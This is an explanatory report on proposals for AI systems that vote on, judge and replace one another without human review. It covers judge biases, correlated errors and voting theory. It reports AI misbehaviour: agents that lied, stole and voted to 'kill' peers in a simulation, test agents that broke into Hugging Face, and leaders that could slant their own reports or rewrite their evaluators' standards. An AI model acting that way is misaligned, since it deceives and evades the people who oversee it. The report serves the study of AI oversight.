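# AI systems that vote on and replace other AI systems: the case for and against selection without human review

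## What the proposal is and how the selection loop works

Selection without human review is a proposed way of governing groups of AI systems. The systems evaluate one another, vote on which of them directs the rest, and replace one that performs badly or breaks its rules, and no person approves the result. Supporters expect AI systems to catch faults in one another that human supervisors would miss or find too late. However, systems built in similar ways may have the same blind spots or shield each other. The full arrangement exists only in written proposals, though researchers have simulated parts of it.

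### Models, agents and leaders

A language model is a program that a developer trains on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then trains further to follow instructions. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as running a program, editing a file or sending a message. It uses the result of each action to choose the next one. Thousands of agents can use the same model at once, each working on its own task. A model family is a group of models that one developer releases under a shared name, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Meta's Llama. Models in a family usually share much of their training. Anyone counting agents' votes needs to know how the agents are related, because the tally is the same whether seven votes come from copies of one model, seven models in one family, or the models of seven competing companies.

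A leader here is an AI system that has authority over other AI systems, for example to assign work, set rules or approve changes. Developers can build that position into the software, or it can emerge as agents work together. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* contrasts the formal hierarchy that OpenAI presented at its 2025 developer conference with newer agents, which form their own structures to suit the task. In a recent set of game tests, researchers at the startup investor Y Combinator and at Olam Labs pitted teams of Claude agents against teams of GPT agents. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, they concluded that the Claude teams had a single leader with a democratic style, while the GPT teams behaved more like a hive. That is an impression from a small number of matches. Agents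 in the same project also wasted time assigning a role when four of the 50 in a shared settlement spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal.

An AI system that people put into political office is a different case. In 2025, after its founder resigned over poor election results, a Japanese party called Path to Renaissance announced that an AI would become its leader. People made that appointment, and no AI system voted on it. OECD's *Japanese Political Party Appoints AI as Leader*, an entry in a monitor of AI incidents whose summary is itself AI-generated, describes a modest job in which the AI would mainly manage the distribution of the party's internal resources and a human assistant would oversee the implementation.

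Another use of the word "leads" also causes confusion. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this means Claude gets a broad instruction and does most of the job itself, under a person's supervision. The figure measures how much of the work Claude does, not its authority over other AI systems.

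### Where the idea comes from

The proposal has no single founding text. Contributors to online AI safety forums have suggested training AI systems in a setting where they can "vote out" an uncooperative system, removing its power to make decisions and use resources. Another forum author imagined several powerful guardian AIs, developed by separate teams, that would monitor one another so that none could do irreparable harm alone. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) describes a much more detailed version. In it, isolated superintelligences (AI systems that surpass every human in all cognitive respects) check one another's claims to be aligned, which roughly means having aims that people would endorse. They then decide by majority which of them to terminate and which to release.

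All of these are sketches by individual authors. Negozio's includes a mathematical proof and pseudocode but no experiment, and it assumes that people already know how to build superintelligences that differ greatly from one another and how to contain them. It also gives no system authority over the others, and when the group terminates a member, nothing replaces it. The full scheme, with a leader, a vote and a replacement, combines several people's suggestions, and no AI laboratory is known to have adopted it.

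The closest thing to a working example comes from a simulated world that the startup Emergence ran for 16 days. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reported that agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Agents could remove a peer from the simulation, but this had no effect outside it.

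### One turn of the loop

In a hypothetical example, a company runs several hundred agents that write software, answer customers and order supplies. One AI system directs them by assigning tasks, setting spending limits and approving changes to their instructions. Every Friday, seven AI evaluators decide whether to keep or replace it. An evaluator is an AI system whose score or vote counts towards choosing, keeping or removing another AI system, and the seven together form the electorate. The selection loop is the repeated cycle of evaluating, voting, removing and installing a replacement.

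Each turn begins with software gathering the week's record of the leader: the instructions it issued, the tasks its agents finished or failed, the money they spent, and any rule it broke. Several hundred agents produce far more text in a week than the evaluators can usefully read, so something has to shorten the record, and whatever does so strongly influences the verdict. A leader that writes its own weekly report can leave out the worst parts. Negozio's protocol partly addresses this problem. When a system submits a proof of its own good alignment, external monitors attach a description of its current hardware and software, which the system cannot write or edit.

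The evaluators then score what they have received. In the company's case, each one reads the file and returns a score from 0 to 10, with 5 as the pass mark, using a written standard that sets the weight given to finished work, cost and broken rules. A designer has to decide whether evaluators can see each other's scores before giving their own. Negozio's systems cannot, so that none can copy another. There is some reason for this precaution even when evaluators gain nothing from copying. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes agents that drifted into agreement over a choice between two meaningless options, with no reward for agreeing. Seven matching scores therefore may not reflect seven separate readings of the file.

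The scores are then counted, and the same scores can keep or remove a leader, depending on the counting rule. Suppose the seven scores are 9, 9, 8, 4, 4, 4 and 4. A company that averages them keeps its leader, because the average is 6, which is above the pass mark. Another company might turn each score into a vote, with any score under 5 counting as a vote to remove. The result is four to three for removal, so the leader is removed under a simple majority rule. If the company instead requires a supermajority, meaning a set share of votes above one half, and sets it at 70 percent, the leader stays because removal takes five of the seven votes.

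Missing votes raise a similar problem. If one of the four dissatisfied evaluators crashes before it returns a score, the vote is tied at three to three, and the rules need a default for ties. Negozio's pseudocode resolves ties cautiously, so if evaluators split evenly over whether a system has hidden messages in its submissions, the charge fails and the system keeps running. A company more worried about a rogue leader than a wrongful dismissal might well choose the opposite default.

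A removal vote, if it passes, shuts down an AI system, deletes it or strips it of its powers. These outcomes differ in how reversible they are. Stripping powers can be as simple as revoking the passwords and digital keys the leader uses to give orders, which an administrator can restore in minutes. A shutdown can be reversed if someone saved the system's working state, but deletion is permanent unless a copy exists elsewhere.

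The leader also has to be unable to control the software that carries out the result, which is hard to arrange. The leader in the example approves changes to other agents' instructions. If those agents include the seven evaluators, the leader can rewrite the standard they use to score it.

In the last step, a successor replaces the removed system. The company might keep a deputy in reserve, hold a new vote among candidates, or start a new copy of the same model with corrected instructions. The new copy is the cheapest option but the weakest remedy, because any fault in the model itself will return. The successor inherits the leader's powers, including any power over the evaluators, such as the power to retire or commission them. The evaluators then judge the successor the next Friday. A successor with power over the evaluators can therefore shape the group that judges it, and a bad choice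 can become harder to correct with each round.

### Three degrees of automation

Nothing in those five steps says where a person stands. Suppose that the evaluators vote five to two to remove the leader.

With an advisory vote, the result goes to the company's operations manager as a recommendation. She reads the file, perhaps asks the two dissenters for their reasons, and decides whether to replace the leader, who stays if she does nothing.

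With a vote subject to veto, the result takes effect at nine on Monday morning unless the manager stops it. She can still say no, but doing nothing now removes the leader instead of keeping it in place. A manager who is busy or absent therefore approves every result by default.

With a self-executing vote, the software revokes the leader's keys seconds after the last score arrives, then starts the successor. The manager may receive a notice. In Negozio's pseudocode, for example, once the majority confirms a charge of hidden messaging, the next instruction terminates the accused system.

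Only the self-executing vote is selection without human review. In this report, human review requires a person with the information, time and authority to stop or reverse a decision of the loop. A manager who is notified of a decision but can do nothing about it is not reviewing it. A manager who can investigate later and reinstate the old leader is reviewing the decision, but this is possible only if the company suspends failed leaders instead of deleting them at once. Even with a formal veto, someone who gets forty such notices an hour lacks the time to review them, so in practice the arrangement is close to a self-executing vote.

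### Why the question is live

Companies now run so many agents, at such speed, that people cannot follow every action. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that, by Anthropic's own account, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor screened every action before it went ahead. It made over a billion decisions that month, more than 370 a second, and blocked about one action in 47,000, or some 21,000 in total.

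A separate system at Anthropic reviews the agents' past actions and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, from which about 50 cases reach a human, according to company figures reported by Mint. Machines are filtering the actions of other machines, but this falls short of machines choosing which of them is in charge. Anthropic also says that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any of the research the company measured.

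The volume of decisions is a weaker argument for a self-executing vote than it first appears. No human supervisor can review hundreds of decisions a second, but the seven evaluators vote only once a week, and a manager can spend an hour reviewing that vote. If a leader is doing damage overnight, software can suspend it and leave the decision on removal until morning. However, an hour is not enough time for the manager to check the file, which condenses a week of activity by hundreds of agents. If an AI system prepared the file, her supposedly independent judgement depends on that system's interpretation.

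In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited a three-person team from METR, a research nonprofit, to investigate. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that around 1,200 agents had worked together and that the team judged a manual analysis of the material "completely infeasible" in the time it had. The team instead relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacks. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis but said they were not confident they would have caught one.

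Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer of the security company HackerOne, argued in IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026) that agents will move too fast for anyone to govern them through a "human in the loop", and that people should oversee the safeguards instead. She has a commercial interest, since her company sells security services, and she does not go as far as proposing that agents choose their own supervisor. Under her approach, people would rely more on the automated judges, whose scores would often be the only account of a leader's conduct that anyone has time to read.

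## How AI systems judge one another

Each of the seven evaluators in the company's weekly vote is a large language model (LLM) instructed to return its verdict in a fixed form. Researchers call using a model this way "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers already do it to rank models and select training data, so there is plenty of evidence on how such judges fail. Most of that evidence comes from judging short answers to set questions, which is much easier than judging how well a system directed other systems for a week.

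### What an evaluator reads and returns

An evaluator can read a candidate's output, a log of its actions, or the candidate's own account of what it did. It can use any of these to choose between two candidates, score one, or rank several.

Suppose the company has two candidates for deputy leader, and each writes a plan for clearing 300 late orders. An evaluator reads both plans and names the better one. This is the simplest verdict to ask for, but it depends heavily on which plan the evaluator reads first. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four model families choose between pairs of answers, then swapped the order and asked again. In 55.4 percent of cases, the judge named a different winner the second time. A common precaution is to ask in both orders and count a reversal as a tie. That cancels the effect of order but also discards any real preference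 the judge had in those cases.

Suppose an evaluator reads the leader's action log, which lists 212 approved purchases, three of them over the spending limit. Under the written standard, the score starts at 10 and drops two points for each breach, so the evaluator returns a 4. The company can compare this score with a pass mark or with scores from other weeks, but judges use the same scale very differently. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten recent models scored one another's work from 1 to 7. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the other models an average of 3.50, while Mistral Large 3 gave them 6.02. Two of the ten judges put at least 81 percent of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. The same pass mark would therefore be strict with one evaluator and almost meaningless with another.

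Finally, suppose an evaluator ranks three candidates by their explanations of why a delivery failed. It ranks the candidate that admits missing a warning first and the one that blames the supplier without evidence last. The risk is that an explanation wins on its wording. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) gave judges multiple-choice answers together with the reasoning behind them. In one test, they attached an explanation written by the judge to a competitor's correct answer. The three stronger judges of the five then chose that answer more often, which improved their accuracy, but only because the explanation had changed.

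### Checking the evaluators

The cleanest way to check an AI judge is to see whether its verdicts are right on tasks with known answers, such as programs that can be run against tests or problems with an answer key. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions right or wrong without a key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71 percent of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. This put the two models in the wrong order, since Llama scored 51 percent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent on a multiple-choice version of the questions, which the researchers could mark with a key.

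When work has no answer key, researchers usually compare the AI judge's verdicts with people's. Awuni and colleagues had two human annotators judge 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The annotators agreed on 266 pairs. On those, the panel of AI judges matched the human verdict 57.1 percent of the time, compared with 42.1 percent for always giving the most common verdict. The two trained annotators disagreed on a third of these ordinary question-and-answer pairs, so human opinion is a noisy standard even for work that people are able to judge.

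Agreement with human judgment is a much weaker standard for an AI evaluator when people cannot judge the work. If a plan has a flaw that both the person and the evaluator miss, their agreement counts as a success. If the evaluator is right and the person is wrong, their disagreement counts as a failure. High agreement on easy cases is also little evidence of how the evaluator will do on hard ones, where a vote on removal is most likely to be close. Goel and colleagues argue that models' mistakes become harder for people to spot as the models improve, but they did not measure this.

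In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted mistakes it also made, and underrated more accurate ones because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A leader more capable than its evaluators could therefore lose points for its best decisions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction for bias can cut the number of verified answers needed by more than half.

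### Self-preference

Self-preference is an evaluator's tendency to rate its own output, or that of closely related models, higher than it deserves. A model that writes better answers than its rivals should choose its own most of the time, so counting those choices cannot distinguish bias from good judgement. Self-preference need not be deliberate, unlike raising a score to save a failing peer.

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked models' preference for their own output to self-recognition. According to later researchers, they found that models that were better at identifying their own news summaries also favoured them more strongly. Mahbub and Feng found a similar link when they looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong. The correlation between recognising an answer as its own and preferring that answer was 0.63, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

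Later studies tried to control for real quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the verdicts of three other models as their standard of quality, but those models may have biases of their own. A model that cannot solve a problem will probably also struggle to judge solutions to it, and may choose its own wrong answer more or less at random. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, addressed this subtler difficulty.

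They first took questions that the judge had got wrong and measured the probability that it would vote for its own wrong answer over a rival's right one. As a control, they then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference. On a set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 54.1 percent and for other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 34 percent, a self-preference of about 20 points. That estimate comes from only 20 problems. Llama-3.2-3B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 30.6 percent, but its self-preference was slightly below zero.

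Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. GPT-4 even supported its own inferior news summaries less than it supported other models' inferior summaries. The remaining bias was concentrated in larger models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it rose steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 series, from 2.8 points in the smallest model tested to 19.3 in the largest, and it reached 23.3 points in Llama-3.3-70B. A company would naturally want its most capable models as evaluators, so the small average bias is not very reassuring.

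Self-preference also extends to models from the same family. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, each judge scored answers from other models, including some from its own family. The researchers compared how different judges scored the same candidate. Gemma's answers received 54.3 percent support from the Gemma judge and an average of 45.9 percent from the other three, a lift of 8.4 points. All four families showed a lift, averaging 6.7 points, with Llama's the smallest at 3.4. Comparing a single judge's scores across families would have made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost unbiased, largely because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The effect was no smaller when the researchers accounted for human verdicts. All the judges were older open-weight models, which anyone can download.

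Chae and colleagues reached a different result with models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and the judges scored these selections, so they saw no model's prose. Seven of the ten judges gave higher average scores to their own selections. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and left out the two judges that barely distinguished between selections. The remaining difference was 0.003 points on the seven-point scale.

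These two findings may be compatible. Awuni and colleagues found that judges predicted text from their own family more easily, and that adjusting for this predictability cut the measured family effect by 61 percent. If familiar wording causes much of the bias, the bias should fade when there is no wording to recognise. However, the models and tasks differ too much to confirm this.

Chae and colleagues told judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The same material scored about 0.4 points higher when it was labelled as the judge's own, and all ten judges showed this effect. A file that labels the system being judged as a copy of the evaluator could therefore change the score before the evaluator has read any evidence.

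### Correlated errors

A company can partly offset self-preference by ensuring that each candidate is related to the same number of evaluators. This does not reduce correlated errors, which are mistakes that several evaluators make on the same cases. When errors are correlated, extra votes add little information.

Measuring them takes some care, because two accurate models often agree simply by both being right. If each answers 90 percent of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81 percent. Goel and colleagues' measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA, corrects for this:

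similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement on a multiple-choice question is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. It equals the product of the two models' probabilities for each option, summed over all the options. The average over all questions is the overall observed agreement. The expected agreement is calculated the same way for two imaginary, independent models, each as accurate as its real counterpart, that spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

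For example, suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options. Independent models would agree on the right option with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and on the same wrong option with probability 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.013. The expected agreement is therefore about 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.75, the similarity is 0.097 ÷ 0.347, or about 0.28. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less often. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, whereas simpler measures count them as a shared failure.

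Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

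Kim and colleagues confirmed the pattern on a larger scale with a simpler measure: how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models on 14,042 questions and the other 349 models on 12,032. The average was 60 percent on the first and 42 percent on the second, compared with 33 and 13 percent if the models had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies with different architectures. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two, so a company looking for independent evaluators could easily have chosen both.

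The same researchers also simulated hiring, which is closer to choosing a leader. Up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants received no interviews. If the firms had chosen independently and at random, that figure would have been about 0.3 percent. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably weak ones whom any sensible firm would reject, so the gap is not all due to error. But an applicant whom one model misjudged was more likely to be misjudged by the next.

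Kohli's test, published in May 2026, converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. Nine judges from seven families labelled 1,000 items in each of three language datasets, where 100 people had already labelled every item. The effective number of votes is the number of judges divided by 1 + (number of judges − 1) × their average error correlation. On the main dataset the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges provided 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. People disagreed about many of the items, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

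*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) tested three frontier models as judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right on 91 to 93 percent of 400 pairs of answers, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Each judge made only about 30 errors, so the correlation is imprecise and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.68. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate it, because judges that gave the right answer would all be marked wrong. The correlation barely changed when the researchers adjusted for how difficult weaker judges found each pair.

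A different kind of automatic judge may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a separate type of automatic judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev, even when given more computation. The study could not determine how much of this overlap came from shared training, literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

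### Peer ratings that decide who stays

None of the judges described so far affected what happened to the systems whose work they scored. *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced DyLAN, an early working system in which agents' ratings of one another decide which of them stay on a team.

One selection method starts with a trial run in which agents with assigned roles, such as programmer, lawyer or mathematician, answer a question over several rounds. Each agent sees the answers from the previous round and rates them from 1 to 5. The software then works backwards from the last round, calculating each agent's contribution as the sum of the ratings it received, each weighted by the contribution of the agent that gave it. It adds up each agent's contributions over all rounds, keeps the agents with the highest totals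 and drops the rest.

Suppose three agents have equal weight in the last round, and the software rescales each agent's ratings of the previous round's answers to add up to 1. The programmer's answer receives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The programmer's contribution to that earlier round is the average, 0.5, so its ratings of the round before that carry half the total weight. Agents that their peers rate highly therefore have more influence over how other agents are scored. In the network as Liu and colleagues define it, each agent also rates its own previous answer, so it could favor itself.

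During the task, a separate model ranks the answers after a round, and only the agents that gave the top answers continue. Work stops early once more than two thirds of the remaining agents agree on an answer.

The gains varied by task. On a programming test, cutting the team from 12 agents to 8 raised the share of problems solved from 76.2 to 82.9 percent, with about a quarter fewer calls to the model. On general knowledge questions, cutting the team from 7 agents to 4 nearly halved the calls but raised accuracy only from 69.5 to 70.5 percent. The largest gain in a single subject was in college mathematics, where accuracy rose from 40 to 65 percent. The winning team there included a mathematician and a programmer, as one would expect, but also an economist and a lawyer. Dropping weak agents mid-task added 1.9 points on mathematics problems and 0.6 on general knowledge.

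DyLAN chose teams for a task, not a leader, and a dropped agent lost only its place on the team. Most of the tests also used one model, GPT-3.5-turbo, for the various roles, so the peers were largely copies of the same model. In the Emergence simulation of 2026, by contrast, agents could vote a peer out of their simulated world.

Research on panels of judges has examined whether judges repeat one another's mistakes, which DyLAN's ratings don't account for. Hossain and colleagues tested a filter that gives less credit to agreement among judges with correlated errors. They found no fixed rule that worked best in every situation, so they used about 100 examples with trusted labels to choose a rule each time. On each of eight datasets of factual claims, this procedure chose an ordinary majority vote and so changed nothing, though it may protect against a bad choice of rule elsewhere.

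### How much the remedies help

Supporters of AI evaluators can reply that the evaluators need not all be copies of one model. Drawing them from several families limits favouritism. Awuni and colleagues found that the make-up of the panel changed 18.5 percent of pairwise results relative to a panel that balanced the families. But the company that made a judge is a poor guide to whether its errors are independent of other judges' errors. When Kohli reduced a panel of nine judges to the best one from each of its seven families, the panel's effective votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. The full panel beat its best single member by 0.2 points on one dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two.

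Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to a judging panel of six leading ones, which raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.88 to 3.83. Majority accuracy rose from 90.0 to 91.5 percent on general answers and from 67.3 to 71.3 percent on safety questions. However, a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3 percent on the general answers, so the larger panel's extra independence did not make up for the weaker judges' mistakes there.

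Hiding who wrote the work is easy, and removing the labels that Chae and colleagues tested would eliminate a shift of about 0.4 points out of seven. Disguising the writing itself has a smaller and less reliable effect. Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. When that answer was wrong, Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy as a judge rose from 26.8 to 33.5 percent, and Kimi-K2's rose from 28.8 to 32.2 percent. Across all cases, whether the judge's own answer was right or wrong, six of nine judges improved, but DeepSeek-V3 lost 2.8 points.

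Self-preference increased under a more thorough disguise, in which each judge rewrote its competitor's answer in the judge's own style. With style no longer a clue, the judges apparently chose the answer they agreed with, and no disguise can remove that preference without changing the answer. A sitting leader is also hard to disguise, since its evaluators may have recently been taking its instructions.

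The objection about self-preference is weakest for tasks with checkable answers. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests, controlling for the judge's uncertainty removed an average of 98.8 percent of the apparent self-preference on maths and 89.3 percent on programming, compared with 67.6 percent on questions about truthfulness. But most of the models tested still showed self-preference on multiple-choice questions, which also have definite answers. The greater benefit of checkable tasks is that software can check them without a judge. In the company's case, a program can count purchases over the limit and tasks that failed their tests. The seven evaluators would still have to judge whether the leader gave the right work to the right agents, and whether a costly decision was reasonable at the time, because a program cannot determine either.

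## Choosing a leader by vote

Voting can make a group more reliable than any of its members. The French mathematician Condorcet explained why in 1785, in what is now called the Condorcet jury theorem. If voters choose between two options, each is right with the same probability above one half, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. Under these conditions, if each of the company's seven evaluators is right about the leader 70 percent of the time, a majority of them is right about 87 percent of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse.

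### What seven honest votes are worth

A simple majority of seven is four. The probability that at least four evaluators are right is the sum of the probabilities that exactly four, five, six or seven are:

35 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3³ + 21 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3² + 7 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3 + 0.7⁷ = 0.227 + 0.318 + 0.247 + 0.082 = 0.874

The evaluators therefore remove a bad leader with probability 0.874. They remove a good leader with probability 0.126, the chance that at least four of them are wrong. With 21 evaluators instead of seven, the probability of removing a bad leader rises to 0.974.

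Requiring five votes for removal lowers the probability of removing a bad leader to 0.647 and that of removing a good one to 0.029. The lower chance of removing a bad leader would matter more if there were only one vote, but the company votes every Friday. If the evaluators' mistakes are independent from week to week, a good leader lasts about eight votes on average under simple majority and about 35 under the five-vote rule, while a bad leader lasts 1.1 and 1.5. The higher threshold therefore does little harm unless a bad leader can do serious damage in an extra week.

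It is generous to assume that the evaluators make fresh mistakes each time they vote, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose the seven evaluators share a single verdict half the time and vote independently the other half, and that each verdict is right 70 percent of the time. A simple majority then removes a bad leader with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.874, or 0.787. Adding more evaluators cannot raise this probability above 0.85.

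| Votes needed to remove | Bad leader goes (independent votes) | Good leader goes (independent votes) | Bad leader goes (half of verdicts shared) | Good leader goes (half of verdicts shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 0.874 | 0.126 | 0.787 | 0.213 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.647 | 0.029 | 0.674 | 0.164 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.329 | 0.004 | 0.515 | 0.152 |

Shared verdicts harm good leaders most. Under the five-vote rule, they raise the risk of wrongly removing a good leader from 0.029 to 0.164. Requiring a sixth vote barely reduces that risk, because evaluators who share a mistake all vote the same way. A supermajority protects against scattered errors but does very little against a blind spot that all the evaluators have, and the tests of correlated errors described earlier suggest that such blind spots are common.

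The 70 percent figure also averages over easy and hard cases. Evaluators might have a 95 percent chance of catching a leader that overspends but only a 40 percent chance of catching one that subtly slants its reports. For slanted reports, the majority of seven independent evaluators would be right with probability 0.290, and the majority of 21 with probability 0.174. Adding evaluators would make the company better at catching overspending but worse at catching slanted reports.

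### Getting everyone to the same result

These calculations assume that one trusted program counts the votes. Without one, evaluators on separate machines have to exchange votes, and each has to work out the result itself. A broken or hostile evaluator could send "remove" to three of the others and "keep" to the other three. Half the group might then treat the leader as removed while the rest still accept its orders.

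Engineers call this a Byzantine fault. The name comes from a 1982 paper in which the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease compared the problem to that of generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. A system is Byzantine fault tolerant if its honest members reach the same decision whatever the faulty ones do. Under the usual assumptions, a group of n members can tolerate f faulty ones only if

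n ≥ 3f + 1

Seven evaluators can tolerate two faulty ones. Those two may never reply, so the group must be able to act on five votes. Any two sets of five share at least three members, and at most two of those are faulty, so at least one honest evaluator belongs to both sets. An honest evaluator does not vote for conflicting decisions, so two conflicting decisions can never each collect five votes. With only six evaluators, the group would have to act on four votes. Two sets of four might share only the two faulty evaluators, which could vote for both decisions and give each of them four votes.

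Only an honest majority is needed if messages always arrive within a known time and every vote carries a digital signature that nobody can forge.

In either case, the guarantee is that the honest evaluators will agree, not that they will be right. An evaluator counts as honest if it follows the procedure, even if it misreads the file. If all five honest evaluators wrongly conclude that the leader is sound, a fault-tolerant procedure ensures that they all act on that mistake. If the honest evaluators are divided, the faulty ones can decide the result.

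A vote can run as designed and still accept a poor answer. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) illustrates this with systems in which one agent at a time acts as leader and proposes an answer, and the others vote for it if it is better than their own. Suppose seven agents write answers of varying quality, and the agent with the fourth-best answer becomes leader. The three agents with worse answers vote for the leader's answer, and the leader's own vote gives it a majority of four out of seven, so it passes although three better answers exist. A two-thirds rule would have required five votes, so only an answer from the top three could have passed.

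Jo's alternative has no leader. All the agents answer, a separate group of evaluators scores every answer, and the answer with the highest score wins. The software combines the scores using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which a few extreme scores cannot move far. On 100 exam questions this method got 71 right, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote and 50 for a majority vote. The comparison was set up in the new method's favour, because Jo assumed that the leader in the voting methods always proposed the worst answer that could still pass.

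In one example, Jo added dishonest evaluators that gave full marks to a bad answer and none to the others. With eight honest evaluators, the correct answer still won against six dishonest ones but lost to the bad answer against seven, even though the honest evaluators were still in the majority.

The company's Friday vote has a weakness similar to that of Jo's leader-based systems. The evaluators judge whether the leader clears a pass mark, so a mediocre leader can pass every week even when a better deputy is available. Comparing the two directly would be fairer, but the deputy has no record as a leader.

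*AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can agree on a leader without a central count. It placed 4, 8 or 16 agents in networks where each could message only its immediate neighbours. After a fixed number of rounds, each agent had to state whether it was the leader, and the group succeeded only if exactly one said yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in every run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 96 percent, Llama 4 Maverick in 56 percent and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 19 percent.

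Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 69 percent of runs on the small networks but in almost none with 100 agents. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better. The transcripts from all the benchmark's coordination tasks still show what can go wrong. Some groups agreed on a method too late to carry it out, and in others each agent followed its own method without telling its neighbours. Agents also tended to accept what their neighbours told them, including mistakes, which is dangerous if one neighbour is hostile.

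The test was also easy in one respect, because any agent was acceptable as leader. A company that wants a good agent as leader would be wise to let ordinary software count the votes.

### When the candidates also vote

So far the evaluators have had nothing to gain from the result. Suppose instead that the seven have to choose a successor from among themselves. An evaluator that votes to get itself chosen can improve its chances by withholding support from its strongest rival, however highly it rates that rival.

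Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, studied groups in which each member nominates one other member and cares only about winning. They called a rule for choosing the winner impartial if a member's nomination never affects whether that member wins. Impartiality removes the motive to lie, but it is hard to combine with other reasonable requirements.

Tamura and Ohseto (2014), in *Impartial nomination correspondences*, summarise two of Holzman and Moulin's results. The first is that no impartial rule that always names one winner can guarantee both that a member nominated by everyone else wins and that a member nominated by nobody loses. The second is that if such a rule depends only on how many nominations each member received, it must choose the same winner whatever the votes. Simply counting nominations, the most obvious way to hold the election, is therefore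 never impartial.

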